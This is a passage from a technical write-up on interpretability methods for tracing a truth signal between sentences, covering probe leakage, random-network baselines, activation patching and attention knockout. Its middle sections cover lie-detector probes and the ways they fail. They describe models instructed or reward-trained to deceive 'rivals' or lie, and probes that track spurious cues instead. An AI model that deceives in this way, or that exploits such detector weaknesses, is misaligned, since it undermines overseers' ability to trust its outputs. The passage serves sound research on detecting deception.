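*Spying on your neighbors* (Klafka and Ettinger, 2020) is a good model for the whole design, although it covers grammar and word meaning instead of truth. Klafka and Ettinger tested what information each word's activation contains about the other words in a sentence. All their main test sentences followed the same five-word pattern, as in "The lawyer questioned the judge." For each word position, they trained a separate probe to predict a property of one target word, such as whether the subject was singular or plural, masculine or feminine, or animate or inanimate.

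Klafka and Ettinger chose the words other than the target so that none of them gave a clue to the label. In present-tense English, verb forms such as "questions" and "question" reveal whether the subject is singular or plural, so the tests of subject number used only past-tense verbs. They checked this by training the same probes on GloVe vectors, which ignore context. The GloVe probes performed at chance at every position except the target word. If a probe on a language model's activations did better at another word, it must have used information that the model had moved there from context.

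Klafka and Ettinger ran a second check on GPT, an early transformer with a causal mask. Probes for the subject's number, gender and animacy were at chance on the word before the subject. From the subject onward, they were almost perfect, and accuracy declined only slightly with distance. The exception was animacy, which was harder to read at the subject noun itself than at later words. The broad pattern held with longer phrases between the words, so it didn't depend on the words being close together.

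In a model with a causal mask, positions before the target word cannot receive information from it, so a probe's score there measures leakage directly. BERT and ELMo also use context to the right of each word, so an above-chance score on an early word could reflect information from a later one instead of leakage.

The city texts allow the same check with the order of the sentences reversed. The researcher trains a probe at the first full stop to predict the truth of the second sentence. If the sentences agree in 80 per cent of texts and the probe detects the first sentence's truth with 95 per cent accuracy, it should score 77 per cent without any information from the second sentence. In a crossed design, it should score 50 per cent. With 1,000 independent test texts, that score should usually fall between about 47 and 53 per cent if only sampling error affects it.

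If the backward probe scores 77 per cent and the forward probe, reading the second full stop, scores 78, there is little reason to think that the first sentence's truth has moved. A forward score of 93 would need another explanation, but the excess wouldn't measure movement precisely, because the model may represent the two sentences' truth with different accuracy. Randomising which sentence comes first makes the comparison fairer. The backward probe also can't detect cues in text after the target, so if a third sentence comes between the target and the reading position, its link with the label needs a separate check.

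Klafka and Ettinger's controls rule out leakage from neighbouring words, but they don't separate a word's properties from its identity. Their probes had a hidden layer of 1,024 units, so they could have identified "waitress" from the verb's representation and mapped it to "feminine". Klafka and Ettinger investigated this by training probes to pick the subject from 30 nouns. Accuracy was far above chance but well below 100 per cent, which they take to mean that models carry general properties more strongly than exact words. The comparison is suggestive, but choosing among 30 nouns is harder than choosing between two labels. Truth adds a further complication because, unlike a noun's gender or number, it depends on how the words in a sentence relate to one another.

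### What an untrained network can carry

If the data contain no leakage, a successful probe shows that information has moved, but training need not be the reason it moved. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, using a task in which the model has to say which of nine numbered sentences has been altered internally. They left the text unchanged and added the same vector to the activations of every word in one sentence. They then tested whether a linear probe could identify the altered sentence from the last token of the prompt. Guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time.

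The main experiment used OLMo 3 32B, with the added vector four times as long as a typical activation. Before training, when the network's weights were random, the probe was 37.2 per cent accurate, compared with 11.3 per cent with shuffled labels. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe reached 98.3 per cent, while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of training, the probe was 99.1 per cent accurate and the model 89.6 per cent.

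The prompt's question wasn't necessary either. In three other random networks, Rubin and colleagues removed the instructions and the question and added a vector eight times the typical length. A probe immediately after the list scored 31.5 per cent, and one 256 tokens later still scored 21.5 per cent. Without the added vector, the scores were 11.5 and 10.9 per cent. When the researchers blocked attention from later tokens to the altered sentence, the alteration no longer changed those tokens' activations at all.

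Random attention weights still mix information from earlier tokens into later ones, so a strong disturbance in one sentence leaves a trace further on. A trace at the second full stop is therefore not evidence that a model has learned to move information there. However, these disturbances were unusually large, and ordinary differences between sentences might leave much fainter traces, since the probe reached only 18.3 per cent in the untrained 32B network with a vector of typical length.

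These random networks can move information, but they contain no information about cities. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested truth probes on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The architecture alone may carry the words of a sentence forward, but it doesn't provide the facts needed to judge whether the sentence is true.

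An untrained network is a useful baseline for cues in the wording. If a probe on its activations at the second full stop can predict whether the Chicago sentence is true, the dataset's wording probably correlates with the label. But the untrained network hasn't learned whether the Hanoi sentence is true, so a result at chance doesn't rule out leakage that depends on that sentence's truth. A researcher still needs the crossed design or the baseline with the first sentence removed.

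*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparisons with random networks more generally. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which an uncorrected analysis appeared to find responses to human emotions in a dead fish. In a similar demonstration, a probe on a BERT model with random weights could partly predict whether film reviews were positive. The paper also suggests randomising only some blocks of a network, or using partly trained checkpoints, because randomising the whole network removes everything it has learned.

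In the trained OLMo model, without the question, Rubin and colleagues' probe scored 14.3 per cent instead of the theoretical 11.1 per cent, even though they had added no vector and the label "altered" was arbitrary. Follow-up tests suggested that the difference was more than sampling error, but the researchers couldn't find the cause. At 256 tokens, strong added vectors gave about the same scores as this control, so the researchers didn't treat those scores as evidence of a signal. If they had compared the scores only with the theoretical 11.1 per cent, the result would have looked positive.

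In the random networks, the probes also depended on the format they were trained on. They still scored 20.6 to 28.9 per cent on new numbered sentences, but only 11.1 to 12.2 per cent when the experimenters removed labels such as "SENTENCE 4". Removing the labels also moved every token closer to the reading position, so the missing numbers may not be the only reason for the drop. If a truth probe's score fell similarly on a new template, that would suggest the probe had learned something about the format, though the truth could still be present in a direction the old probe doesn't measure.

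### When two labels coincide in training

Perfect aliasing is the extreme case of a correlated cue, with $a = 1$ in the training data. In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, a probe trained only on allies can be scored on rivals against either the true bit or the required answer. These labels are opposite for rivals, so the two AUROCs sum to one, and the probe that scored 0.006 for the true bit would score 0.994 for the required answer.

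More testing on ally conversations can't resolve the ambiguity. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B several different instructions about when to deceive rivals. For one instruction, a probe trained on it and a probe trained earlier on a different instruction both classified held-out ally conversations perfectly, so an ordinary validation set would have given no reason to prefer either. On the same rival conversations, their AUROCs for the true bit were 0.080 and 0.986.

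A probe can still learn the correct label under aliasing. Two reward-trained models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the true bit, yet probes for the true bit trained on ally conversations scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival conversations. The training labels allowed both interpretations, so something else about the activations or the fitting method determined which one the probe followed. When Jayabahu trained on both ally and rival conversations, the probe for the true bit scored 1.000 in both models.

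Partial aliasing is common in lie detection, where researchers often tell a model to be honest in half the conversations and to lie in the other half. Let $d_h$ be the rate at which the model lies when told to be honest, and $d_d$ the rate at which it lies when told to lie. Jayabahu gives the agreement between "the instruction was to lie" and "the model lied" as

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-d_h) + d_d\big].$$

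If the model lies 2 per cent of the time under the honest instruction and 90 per cent under the other, the agreement is 94 per cent. By the leakage formula with $r = 1$, a probe that detects only the instruction will identify lies with 94 per cent accuracy. It is wrong only when the model disobeys, and those are the cases that would show whether it detects lies at all.

### Spurious cues in lie detectors

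The main dataset in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* contains 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered questions both as a normal assistant and in one of 15 roles with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The normal answers were true and the role-played answers were false, so the system prompt alone revealed every label.

To break that link, the experimenters inserted both the true and the false answer after the same role-play prompt. They also built three smaller tests in which truth conflicted with another cue. In the likelihood test, a scoring rule and examples made the false answer more probable. In the persona test, the prompt described a character who privately believed the false answer. In the compliance test, only the false answer followed a formatting instruction. For example, when asked for $7+6$ in square brackets, the model gave either "(13)"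 or "[11]". In the leakage formula, these tests set $a$ close to zero, so a probe that relies on the cue should score below chance.

The table gives AUROCs for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A higher score means the probe more often ranked true answers above false ones.

| Training data | Original prompts | Same role-play prompt | Likelihood | Persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
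| True and false statements, including negations | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts stated under honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New mixture with forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

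Cooney and colleagues' probe, which reads a later reply, scored 0.901 when the prompt revealed the label and 0.328 when it didn't. The second condition also made true answers less likely and less compliant than false ones, so removing the prompt cue may explain only part of the drop. But because the prompt revealed the label in the first condition, the 0.901 score clearly couldn't establish that information about the answer's truth had reached the reply.

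All the earlier probes in the table did badly on the compliance test, including the one trained on negated statements. The new probe's training data was similar, but it also included some yes-or-no questions where the prompt told the model always to give the factually wrong answer. The experimenters inserted both answers and labelled them by factual truth, so following the instruction no longer correlated with being right.

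The new probe's perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising because its designers chose the training data to remove those cues. Its 0.976 under the shared role-play prompts is more informative, because the training data contained no such roles. That result also depends on counting answers as true or false by the assistant's normal beliefs, so a probe that tracked the character's beliefs would be marked wrong. There may also be other cues. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe of Cooney and colleagues scored almost perfectly on all three of the smaller tests but only 0.171 under the shared role-play prompts.

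Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two other deception probes on false or deceptive-sounding statements that weren't attempts to deceive. These included sarcastic answers, wrong answers required by a game, an actor's lines and translations of someone else's lie. The probes often classified them as deceptive. Gupta and colleagues recommend including such cases in any evaluation of a deception probe, to check that it responds to more than falsehood or a suspicious setting.

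The correct answers on these cases are different for a truth probe. If the first sentence of a city text, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", is part of a quiz that asks for wrong answers, it is still false, and a probe at the second full stop should classify it as false. A dataset with joking and serious versions of each sentence, with truth values balanced in each, would show whether the probe's output depends on the sentence's truth or on the tone of the surrounding text.

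## Activation patching at the position the probe reads

With balanced data and suitable baselines, a researcher can show that information about the Chicago sentence reaches the second full stop. Activation patching can then test whether the model uses that information there. The researcher changes the vector at that full stop and checks whether the model's answer changes.

The model needs a question to answer, so the researcher adds one to the city text:

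> The city of Chicago is in Canada. The city of Hanoi is in Vietnam. The first statement is:

A model that can do the task should continue with "FALSE", or with "TRUE" if "Toronto" replaces "Chicago".

### One patch, step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the basic procedure. Applied to the second full stop, it has four steps:

1. Run the model on the Toronto text (the *donor*) and save the residual-stream vector at the second full stop after some layer, say the fifteenth.
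2. Run the model on the Chicago text (the *recipient*) and record its answer.
3. Run the Chicago text again, but replace the vector at the second full stop with the saved one. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Compare the answers from steps 2 and 3.

A good measure of the answer is the gap between the scores, or *logits*, that the model gives the two words before it converts scores into probabilities:

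$$L = \text{logit}(\text{TRUE}) - \text{logit}(\text{FALSE}).$$

This equals the log-odds of "TRUE" against "FALSE". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change in $L$ by the distance between the two unpatched runs:

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{recipient}}}{L_{\text{donor}} - L_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

$R$ is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the model answers as it would for the donor text. Suppose $L$ is 2 for the Toronto text, −3 for the Chicago text, and −0.5 after the patch. Then $R = 2.5/5 = 0.5$. The patch raises the probability of "TRUE" relative to "FALSE" from 5 to 38 per cent, but the model still prefers "FALSE", so a count of changed answers would miss the effect. Probabilities are also an imperfect measure because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability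 by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

Log-odds can also mislead. If a patch only damages the model, so that both answers become about equally likely, $L$ goes to about 0 and $R = 3/5 = 0.6$, which is higher than for the patch above. Patching from a second donor whose first sentence is also false would distinguish damage from a truth signal, because damage would again bring $L$ to about 0, while a truth signal would leave it near −3.

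The donor and recipient should also have the same number of tokens and differ as little as possible. An older method makes the second text by adding random noise to the vectors of the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the words for similar ones in a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The largest effects in the feed-forward layers were two to five times as large with noise as with swapped words. They suspect that noise breaks some of the model's normal mechanisms, and they recommend swapping words.

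### Adding a signal or taking one away

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. *Denoising* puts an activation from a text that produces some behaviour into a text that doesn't, which tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising* does the reverse and tests whether the original activation was necessary.

Patching in the two directions can give opposite results. Suppose both full stops in the Chicago text mark the first sentence as false, and the model answers "FALSE" if either does. Copying the second full stop's vector from the Chicago text into the Toronto text then produces "FALSE", so the signal there is sufficient. Copying the Toronto vector into the Chicago text removes only one of the two marks, and the answer stays "FALSE", so the signal isn't necessary. If the model instead needed both marks, only the second patch would change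 the answer. A researcher who tried only one direction could wrongly conclude that the model ignores the second full stop.

A successful patch also doesn't show that the model computed the signal at the patched token. A vector saved after layer 15 includes everything that attention brought to that token in the first fifteen layers.

### The states that Marks and Tegmark located

Marks and Tegmark used patching to decide where to train their probes. Their prompt for LLaMA-2-13B contained two correctly labeled statements, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and saved the residual-stream vector for every token at every layer. They then inserted these vectors into the Chicago run one at a time and recorded the log-probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE".

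Three groups of vectors clearly influenced the answer. The first was over the city's name and probably represents which city it is. The second was at the end of the prompt and encodes the answer. When the experimenters converted these vectors directly into next-token scores, words like "true" and "TRUE" scored highest. The third group was over the statement's last word and its full stop.

Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that this last group stores whether the statement is true, because its position suggests it holds information about the whole statement and because changing it changes the answer. But the patch replaces the whole vector, which can contain "Toronto" as well as "true". The patch would have the same effect if the model read the city's name from the full stop and compared it with "Canada" at the end of the prompt.

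The vector at the position the probe reads very likely encodes any name in the sentence. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct a sentence from the vector at its full stop, and for simple subject–verb–object sentences they were perfectly accurate at every layer tested. Patching the whole vector therefore transfers the words along with any truth value.

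In a narrower intervention, Marks and Tegmark added the difference of means, $\theta$, to the vectors over the end of a false statement, and subtracted it for a true one. They measured the result as they did for $R$, but with probabilities instead of logits. A direction learned from city statements and applied to Spanish–English translations scored 0.77 for turning false into true and 0.90 for the reverse. The translations contain no cities, so a leftover city name can't explain this. But a direction learned from text with likely and unlikely last words, unrelated to facts, still scored 0.70 and 0.54. True translations are also much more probable than false ones (the correlation is 0.95), so some of the effect may come from how plausible the statement seems.

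The role of the full stop varies between models and datasets. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models both showed the effect at the end of the statement, while the 70-billion-parameter model showed it for cities but not for translations. In all these experiments, the full stop belonged to the statement that the model was judging, so they don't show whether the model uses information about that statement at the end of a different sentence.

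### Choosing donors for the two-sentence text

Replacing Chicago with Toronto changes both the city and the truth value. To separate their effects, the researcher needs donors that change one without the other. Every donor should keep the Hanoi sentence, so that the second sentence's truth can't affect the result.

For a donor with the *same truth value but different names*, the researcher can use "The city of Toronto is in the United States." This is also false, so if the model takes only a truth value from the second full stop, its answer should stay "FALSE". If the model takes a name from there and combines it with a name from the original first sentence, it will get either Toronto with Canada or Chicago with the United States. Both pairs are true, so the answer should move towards "TRUE". An unrelated false sentence, such as one placing Lagos in Peru, would miss this, because mixing its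 names with Chicago and Canada gives only false pairs. (In practice the researcher would pick names with matching token counts, which "Canada" and "the United States" don't have.)

The researcher can use "The city of Chicago is outside Canada" as a donor with the same names but the opposite truth value. Patching in a truth signal should change the answer to "TRUE", while patching in the names alone should leave it at "FALSE".

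That donor still has a weakness, because if the model also carries the word "outside" to the second full stop, it could compute the truth value again from there. More generally, a model that reads the donor's complete sentence will give the same answer as one that reads the donor's truth value directly. The researcher can test for this by ending the text with a different question, "The city in the first statement is:". Because of the causal mask, the vector at the second full stop is the same whichever question follows, so the saved vectors work for both. If the Toronto donor makes the model answer "Toronto", the model is reading names from the second full stop.

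The five explanations predict the following when the recipient is the Chicago text. Content movement has two rows because the model may or may not read the moved names.

| Explanation | True or false? Donor: Toronto in the United States | True or false? Donor: Chicago outside Canada | Which city? Donor: Toronto in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second sentence predicts the label | FALSE | FALSE | Chicago |
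| The probe memorised its training items | FALSE | FALSE | Chicago |
| Content moved, and the model doesn't read it there | FALSE | FALSE | Chicago |
| Content moved, and the model reads it there | TRUE if it mixes names from both texts, otherwise FALSE | TRUE if "outside" moved too, otherwise FALSE | Toronto |
| The truth value moved, unused | FALSE | FALSE | Chicago |
| The truth value moved, and the model uses it | FALSE | TRUE | Chicago |

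Only the last row predicts FALSE, TRUE, Chicago. The pattern isn't quite conclusive, because a model might read names from the second full stop when judging truth but from the first sentence when naming the city. If nothing changes in any column, we need the crossed design to tell leakage from a signal that is present but unused.

The model might also read both the names and the truth value at the second full stop. The researcher can then average the vector there over many texts with a true first sentence, subtract the average over texts with a false one, and add the difference at the same position in the Chicago run. If every city and country appears equally often in both groups, the separate contributions of the names cancel. Marks and Tegmark used the same intervention one sentence earlier. If adding the difference changes the answer, the model can use a truth signal at the second full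 stop.

The researcher can also ask about the second sentence with the prompt "The second statement is:". If the patch carries a signal about only the first sentence, the model should still answer "TRUE" whichever donor the researcher uses. If a donor with a false first sentence makes the model call the Hanoi sentence false, the patch may carry the general reliability signal discussed earlier, or it may just make the model favour the word "FALSE".

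Labelled examples at the start of the prompt could also affect the result. Marks and Tegmark left them out when they later examined the activations, so that the model would not be "primed" to consider truth. After several examples that ask about the first of two statements, a model might prepare the answer at the second full stop, even if it wouldn't do so in ordinary text. As Heimersheim and Nanda stress, patching results apply only to the kind of prompt tested.

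### How much punctuation carries

*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* fine-tuned three small models before experimenting on them: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), a DeepSeek model (1.3 billion) and a Gemma model (2 billion). The training data were short texts of facts and rules, each followed by a question with the answer true, false or unknown.

In the tests described earlier, the experimenters zeroed either the punctuation or everything else. Full stops and question marks together were necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's. In GPT-2, the full stops were necessary in the early layers, but in the last five layers the question mark was necessary and sufficient by itself. The experimenters suggest that information moves from the full stops to the question mark around layer 7. If so, patching a full stop in a later layer could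 have little effect even though the model had used it earlier.

They also patched the first full stop. One text might start "Dave is nice" and the other "Ben is purple". They copied the full stop's vector from the second text into the first and asked, "Is Ben purple?" DeepSeek gave the answer expected from the second text just over 20 per cent of the time at most layers, but about 60 per cent at layer 4. GPT-2's score also peaked at layer 4, while Gemma showed almost no effect. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, patching the words of the first sentence had lost much of its effect by the layer where patching the full stop worked best, which is what we would expect if the information had just moved from the words to the full stop.

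This is evidence that some models use what they store at a full stop, but here they seem to use the sentence's content rather than its truth value. To answer whether Ben is purple, the model needs information about the person described and his color, so a stored "true" alone wouldn't help. The full stop also belonged to the sentence in question, so this experiment doesn't test whether information moves into a later sentence.

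In their rhyming study, Ma and Rui patched a token after the relevant word. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in a word such as "fright". Ma and Rui replaced the vector at the line break with one from a text that ended in "fear", then counted how often the new second line rhymed with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of completions did, with the peak at layer 33. Patching the rhyme word itself worked well in early layers but much less well from about layer 30, so the model seems to switch from relying on the word to relying on the line break at around that depth.

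None of the other 13 models did this. The table shows the percentage of second lines that rhymed with the donor's word when Ma and Rui patched all layers at once.

| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

The Gemma result comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs. But the difference between Gemma and the other models is much larger than that variation, and a method that adds an averaged difference between rhyme groups showed the same pattern.

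Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They replaced only the rhyme word's vector in one run, saved these heads' resulting outputs at the line break, and inserted them into an otherwise normal run. This produced the donor's rhyme 57 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of the effect of patching the whole vector. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

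Even this patching result doesn't show which information moved. The donor changes both the word and its sound, so the model might carry "fear" to the line break and compute the rhyme later, just as it might carry "Toronto" and compute whether the statement is true later. Ma and Rui also note that the vector at the line break might influence the model only when someone inserts it artificially.

### When real use looks like no use

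At the end of the city text, the model can attend directly to "Chicago", "Canada" and both full stops. If it usually reads the truth value from the first full stop but could also read it from the second, patching only the second may have no effect. A null result is therefore weak evidence that the model never uses the signal.

Models can also compensate for an intervention. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when experimenters disabled one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70 per cent. At that rate, if the signal at the second full stop normally contributes 2 to the log-odds, removing it would change them by only 0.6. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation for individual heads across ordinary training text, but it was imperfect and noisy,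 so there is no standard correction.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposing components are already active before anyone intervenes, so the apparent repair may not be repair. Suppose one component adds 2 to the log-odds and another, which responds to it, subtracts 1.4. Removing the first also removes the second's response, so the total falls by only 0.6, as it would if a backup had made up the other 1.4. Either way, the patch understates how much the first component contributes.

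Researchers can look for redundancy by patching several positions together. Suppose patching the second full stop alone gives $R = 0.05$, the first alone gives 0.3, and both together give 0.9. The second clearly matters once the first no longer carries conflicting information. The same applies to attention heads. In the rhyming study, no single head had a measurable effect and the top three together did almost nothing, but the top five together produced the donor's rhyme 46 per cent of the time.

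### When the patch creates the effect

After a patch, the activation at the second full stop may represent the first sentence as true while the activation at the first full stop still represents it as false. Each activation comes from an ordinary text, but no ordinary text produces both, so the model's response to the combination may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

Setting vectors to zero is a more drastic change. In one of the GPT-2 experiments on punctuation, accuracy was high when only the question mark kept its layer 4 vector, and fell as more of the other words kept theirs. The experimenters suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. Whatever the reason, a token that is sufficient when nearly all other vectors are zero may not be what the model relies on when it processes a whole text.

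*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term *hidden pathway* for a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations but affects behaviour after an intervention. Only some unnatural activations cause trouble, and it is hard to tell which. To study this, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) added pathways to real models that had no effect on the test prompts, then scored methods for detecting interventions that activate them. The paper also cites a finding that errors from interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activations, which is a reason to prefer donors that differ from the recipient by one word.

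Patching a single direction raises a further problem, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate with a tiny network. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes its output as

$$0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The first hidden value varies with the input but can't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third does any work. To patch along a direction $v$ of length one, the experimenter changes the recipient's activation $h$ by the donor's difference along that direction:

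$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big[v\cdot(h_{\text{donor}} - h)\big]\,v.$$

If the recipient has $x = 1$, the donor has $x = 5$, and $v$ points equally along the first two values, the patch turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, which matches the donor's. Yet the patch leaves the third value unchanged, and that is the only value the network normally uses. The disconnected first value differs between the texts, and patching along $v$ uses that difference to activate the dormant second value.

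Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with the name that appears only once. The researchers searched for a direction that would make the model choose the repeated name instead. In the table, a fall of 100 per cent means the two names are equally likely on average.

| What they patched | Fall in log-odds of the right name | Answers changed |
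|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in a feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The feed-forward layer's whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the relevant heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual-stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

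Patching the feed-forward direction had a sizeable effect, although replacing the layer's whole activation slightly helped the model. All three patches worked in the residual stream.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling the first result an illusion. In their view, such directions reflect how networks spread information across many values. They also show that removing the disconnected part of a direction, as the proposed test does, can make a good direction fail. In the tiny network, the third value is the only one the network uses to compute its output. Patching it gives the correct output of 5, but patching only the part of that direction that can affect the output gives 1.8, so the test would wrongly count the direction as illusory.

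They also regard the GPT-2 experiment as a null result, because the feed-forward direction changed only about 4 per cent of answers. A large percentage fall in log-odds can mean very little, since a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 reduces the log-odds by about 50 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same behaviour, so one that moves the log-odds halfway matters even if it rarely changes an answer by itself.

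Wu and colleagues' criticism of the decomposition test seems right. But the comparison with the whole activation doesn't depend on that test, and it is hard to see why replacing a layer's whole activation wouldn't produce the effect if the layer normally carries the signal. Two signals in the layer might normally cancel each other out, though Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely. For patches at the second full stop, it is safest to report results for both the single direction and the whole vector, and to be suspicious if only the single direction has an effect.

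The problem is less serious for truth probes for two reasons. First, these probes usually read the residual stream. Every update to a token's vector passes through that stream, so no earlier component can bypass the patch at that token, though information can still travel through other tokens. Second, the difference of means can't contain a completely dormant direction, because the average along such a direction is the same for true and false texts. A direction found by searching for the largest effect on the output can contain one.

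Even with well-chosen donors, a successful patch doesn't show where the signal originated. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, warn that a component that looks important in activation patching may only collect or amplify signals from earlier ones. If the second full stop only passes on a truth value from the first sentence, then truth has moved. But the patch would work equally well if only the names had moved and the model compared them at the second full stop. Distinguishing these cases requires intervening on the first sentence and on the attention that connects it to the second.

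## Tracing the signal from one sentence to another

Patching the second full stop tests whether the model uses what it stores there. To test whether information about the truth of the Chicago sentence reached that position at all, a researcher can intervene upstream and measure the probe's output instead of the model's answer. The researcher can edit the activations of the Chicago sentence and see whether the probe's output at the second full stop changes, or use attention knockout to stop later tokens from attending to the Chicago sentence.

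### Editing the first sentence and reading the probe later

Suppose the researcher adds a vector $\delta$ to the first full stop's activation, pointing along a truth direction learned from single sentences. The text itself doesn't change. If the attention weights also stay the same, and leaving out normalisation, the next layer's attention shifts the activation at the second full stop by

$$\Delta x_i = \sum_h a_{ij}^{h}\,\delta\, W_V^{h} W_O^{h},$$

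where $j$ is the first full stop and $i$ the second. The score of a linear probe with weights $w$ then changes by $w\cdot\Delta x_i$. Later layers add further effects, some of them through the tokens in between.

Attention heads pass on many kinds of information, so adding a vector unrelated to truth would often change the score slightly too. The researcher needs to compare the truth edit with random vectors of the same length, and with a vector that changes the city but not the truth value, such as the average difference between Chicago and Detroit. An edit after layer 20 can't affect anything that attention moved in layer 12, so a null result at one layer is weak evidence that no truth information moved between the sentences.

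Even a leaky probe can respond to such an edit. The probe may actually track the Hanoi sentence because the two sentences agreed in 80 per cent of its training texts. If the model treats statements that follow a falsehood as less likely to be true, making the Chicago sentence look false will weaken the Hanoi sentence's truth signal and lower the probe's score. Training the probe on a crossed design helps, as does using a separate probe to check whether the Hanoi sentence's truth signal also changes.

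Schouten and colleagues made this kind of edit in Llama-2-13B, using the EntailmentBank science questions. In layers 8 to 14, they shifted the premise's activations along a truth direction at the word "correct" or "incorrect" and at the full stop after it. The shift equalled the distance between the average true statement and the average false one. They then read the hypothesis with a probe that used the same direction. When they shifted premises that the text called correct towards "false", the probability of entailed hypotheses fell and that of contradicted hypotheses rose. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points, for entailed hypotheses. For comparison, replacing "correct" with "incorrect" in the premise lowered the average probability of entailed hypotheses in this model by 9 to 28 points, depending on the probe.

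Leakage from the wording can't explain the result, because the text didn't change and only attention connects the premise to the hypothesis. A head that merely copied the truth direction forward can't easily explain it either. The copy should shift the probe's output about equally whether the text labels the hypothesis correct or incorrect, and the combined score described earlier cancels shifts common to both cases.

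Damage from the edit is harder to rule out. If the edit only made the premise less usable, entailed hypotheses would fall towards 50 per cent and contradicted ones would rise towards it, which is the pattern Schouten and colleagues found. Random shifts of equal length would test this, but they compared only directions from truth probes. They also tried the reverse edit, pushing premises labelled incorrect in the text towards "true", but their discussion covers only the first edit. The reverse edit is a better test because damage should again move both kinds of hypothesis towards 50 per cent, while a truth signal should move them apart.

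If the effect does come from truth, it shows that something about the premise's truth value reached the hypothesis and changed how the model evaluated it. It doesn't show that the premise's truth can be read there separately, because the probe measured the truth of the hypothesis. The edit also covered the words "correct" and "incorrect", so it may have changed how firmly the text seemed to affirm the premise rather than whether the model treated the premise as true.

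### Blocking attention, including the detours

Attention knockout changes the attention weights directly. Let $s_{ij}$ be the raw score that determines how much token $i$ attends to token $j$, $T$ the tokens of the target sentence, and $B$ the tokens that may no longer read them. The weights become

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}+m_{ij})}{\sum_{j'\le i}\exp(s_{ij'}+m_{ij'})}, \qquad m_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } i\in B \text{ and } j\in T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

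Since $\exp(-\infty)=0$, the blocked weights become zero and the others are scaled up so that they still sum to one. If 30 per cent of the second full stop's attention had been on the Chicago sentence, every other weight would grow by a factor of $1/0.7$, or about 1.43. Setting the weights to zero after the softmax avoids this growth but makes the whole update smaller. Either method changes the activation for reasons unrelated to the missing information, so the researcher should also block other tokens that receive a similar amount of attention, for comparison. The first token of a text needs special care, because many heads direct spare attention to it even when it supplies no useful information.

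Choosing only the reading position for $B$ leaves indirect routes open. "Hanoi" can attend to the Chicago sentence in one layer, and the second full stop can attend to "Hanoi" in a later one. If the probe reads the activation after layer 15, the second full stop can attend to the first sentence directly in any of 15 layers. With seven words in between and 105 ways to choose an earlier and a later layer, there are also $7\times105 = 735$ two-step routes, without counting separate heads or longer chains.

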